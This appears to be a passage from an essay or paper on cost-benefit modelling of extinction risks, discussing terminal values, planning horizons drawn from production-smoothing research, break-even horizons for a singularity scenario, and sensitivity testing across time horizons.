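The last row shows that halving later value can be too weak a test. It barely changes the 91% result, although stopping after a century would reduce it to 26%. Later years make up so much of the total that half their value still outweighs everything else. When a model has no end date, the reader should also try a terminal value of zero, which shows how much of the answer comes from the distant future. If the result changes a lot, the assumptions about later years need defending, but that doesn't mean zero is the right value.

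*Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem*, an operations research paper about scheduling factory production, defines the planning horizon as the shortest period long enough to give the best decision today. Looking further ahead would not change that decision. In the production problem, a planning horizon can occur when a factory's stock runs out or its warehouse is full, because such a bottleneck separates earlier decisions from later ones.

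Extinction decisions have no comparable bottleneck, because every later year depends on people having survived the earlier ones. For a particular risk, though, the break-even horizon provides a similar stopping point. For the undiscounted singularity with γ = 2, that horizon is 133 years at a 5% risk and 714 years at a 1% risk. Counting years beyond it doesn't change the decision to refuse the risk.

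Doubling the horizon once may not be enough to show whether the recommendation depends on it. A 1% risk passes the cost-benefit test at horizons of 100, 200 and 400 years but fails at 800. If the recommendation keeps changing, or changes at a horizon the modeller has no principled reason to choose, the modeller should report where it changes along with the recommended risk.
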